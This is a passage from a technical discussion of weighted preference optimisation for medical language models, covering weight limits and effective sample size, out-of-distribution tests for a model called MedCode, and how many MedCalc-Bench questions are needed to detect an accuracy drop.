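Limiting the range of the weights guarantees a minimum effective sample size. If the largest weight is r times the smallest, this minimum is 4r/(1 + r)² of the number of pairs. MMedPO's limits give r = 1.67, which guarantees at least 94%, compared with 75% for r = 3 and 33% for r = 10. A minimum weight would also prevent wDPO from nearly eliminating the updates for badly misranked pairs. With a minimum of 0.2, a pair with a gap of 10 would keep a fifth of its DPO update instead of about one part in 11,000. The case for limits rests on this arithmetic, since neither medical study compared different ranges.

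The weights also need testing on data that was not used to tune them. For MedCode, these tests could include calculators missing from the training set, intensive-care records with abnormal potassium or carbon dioxide values, and notes that are identical except for the patient's sex, which would expose the hidden error in the GFR script. General benchmarks can show whether other skills have declined, and blind comparisons by doctors can show whether the answers are useful in practice.

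Each of these tests needs roughly 680 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. MedCalc-Bench has only 241 questions on physical measurements and 40 on dosage.
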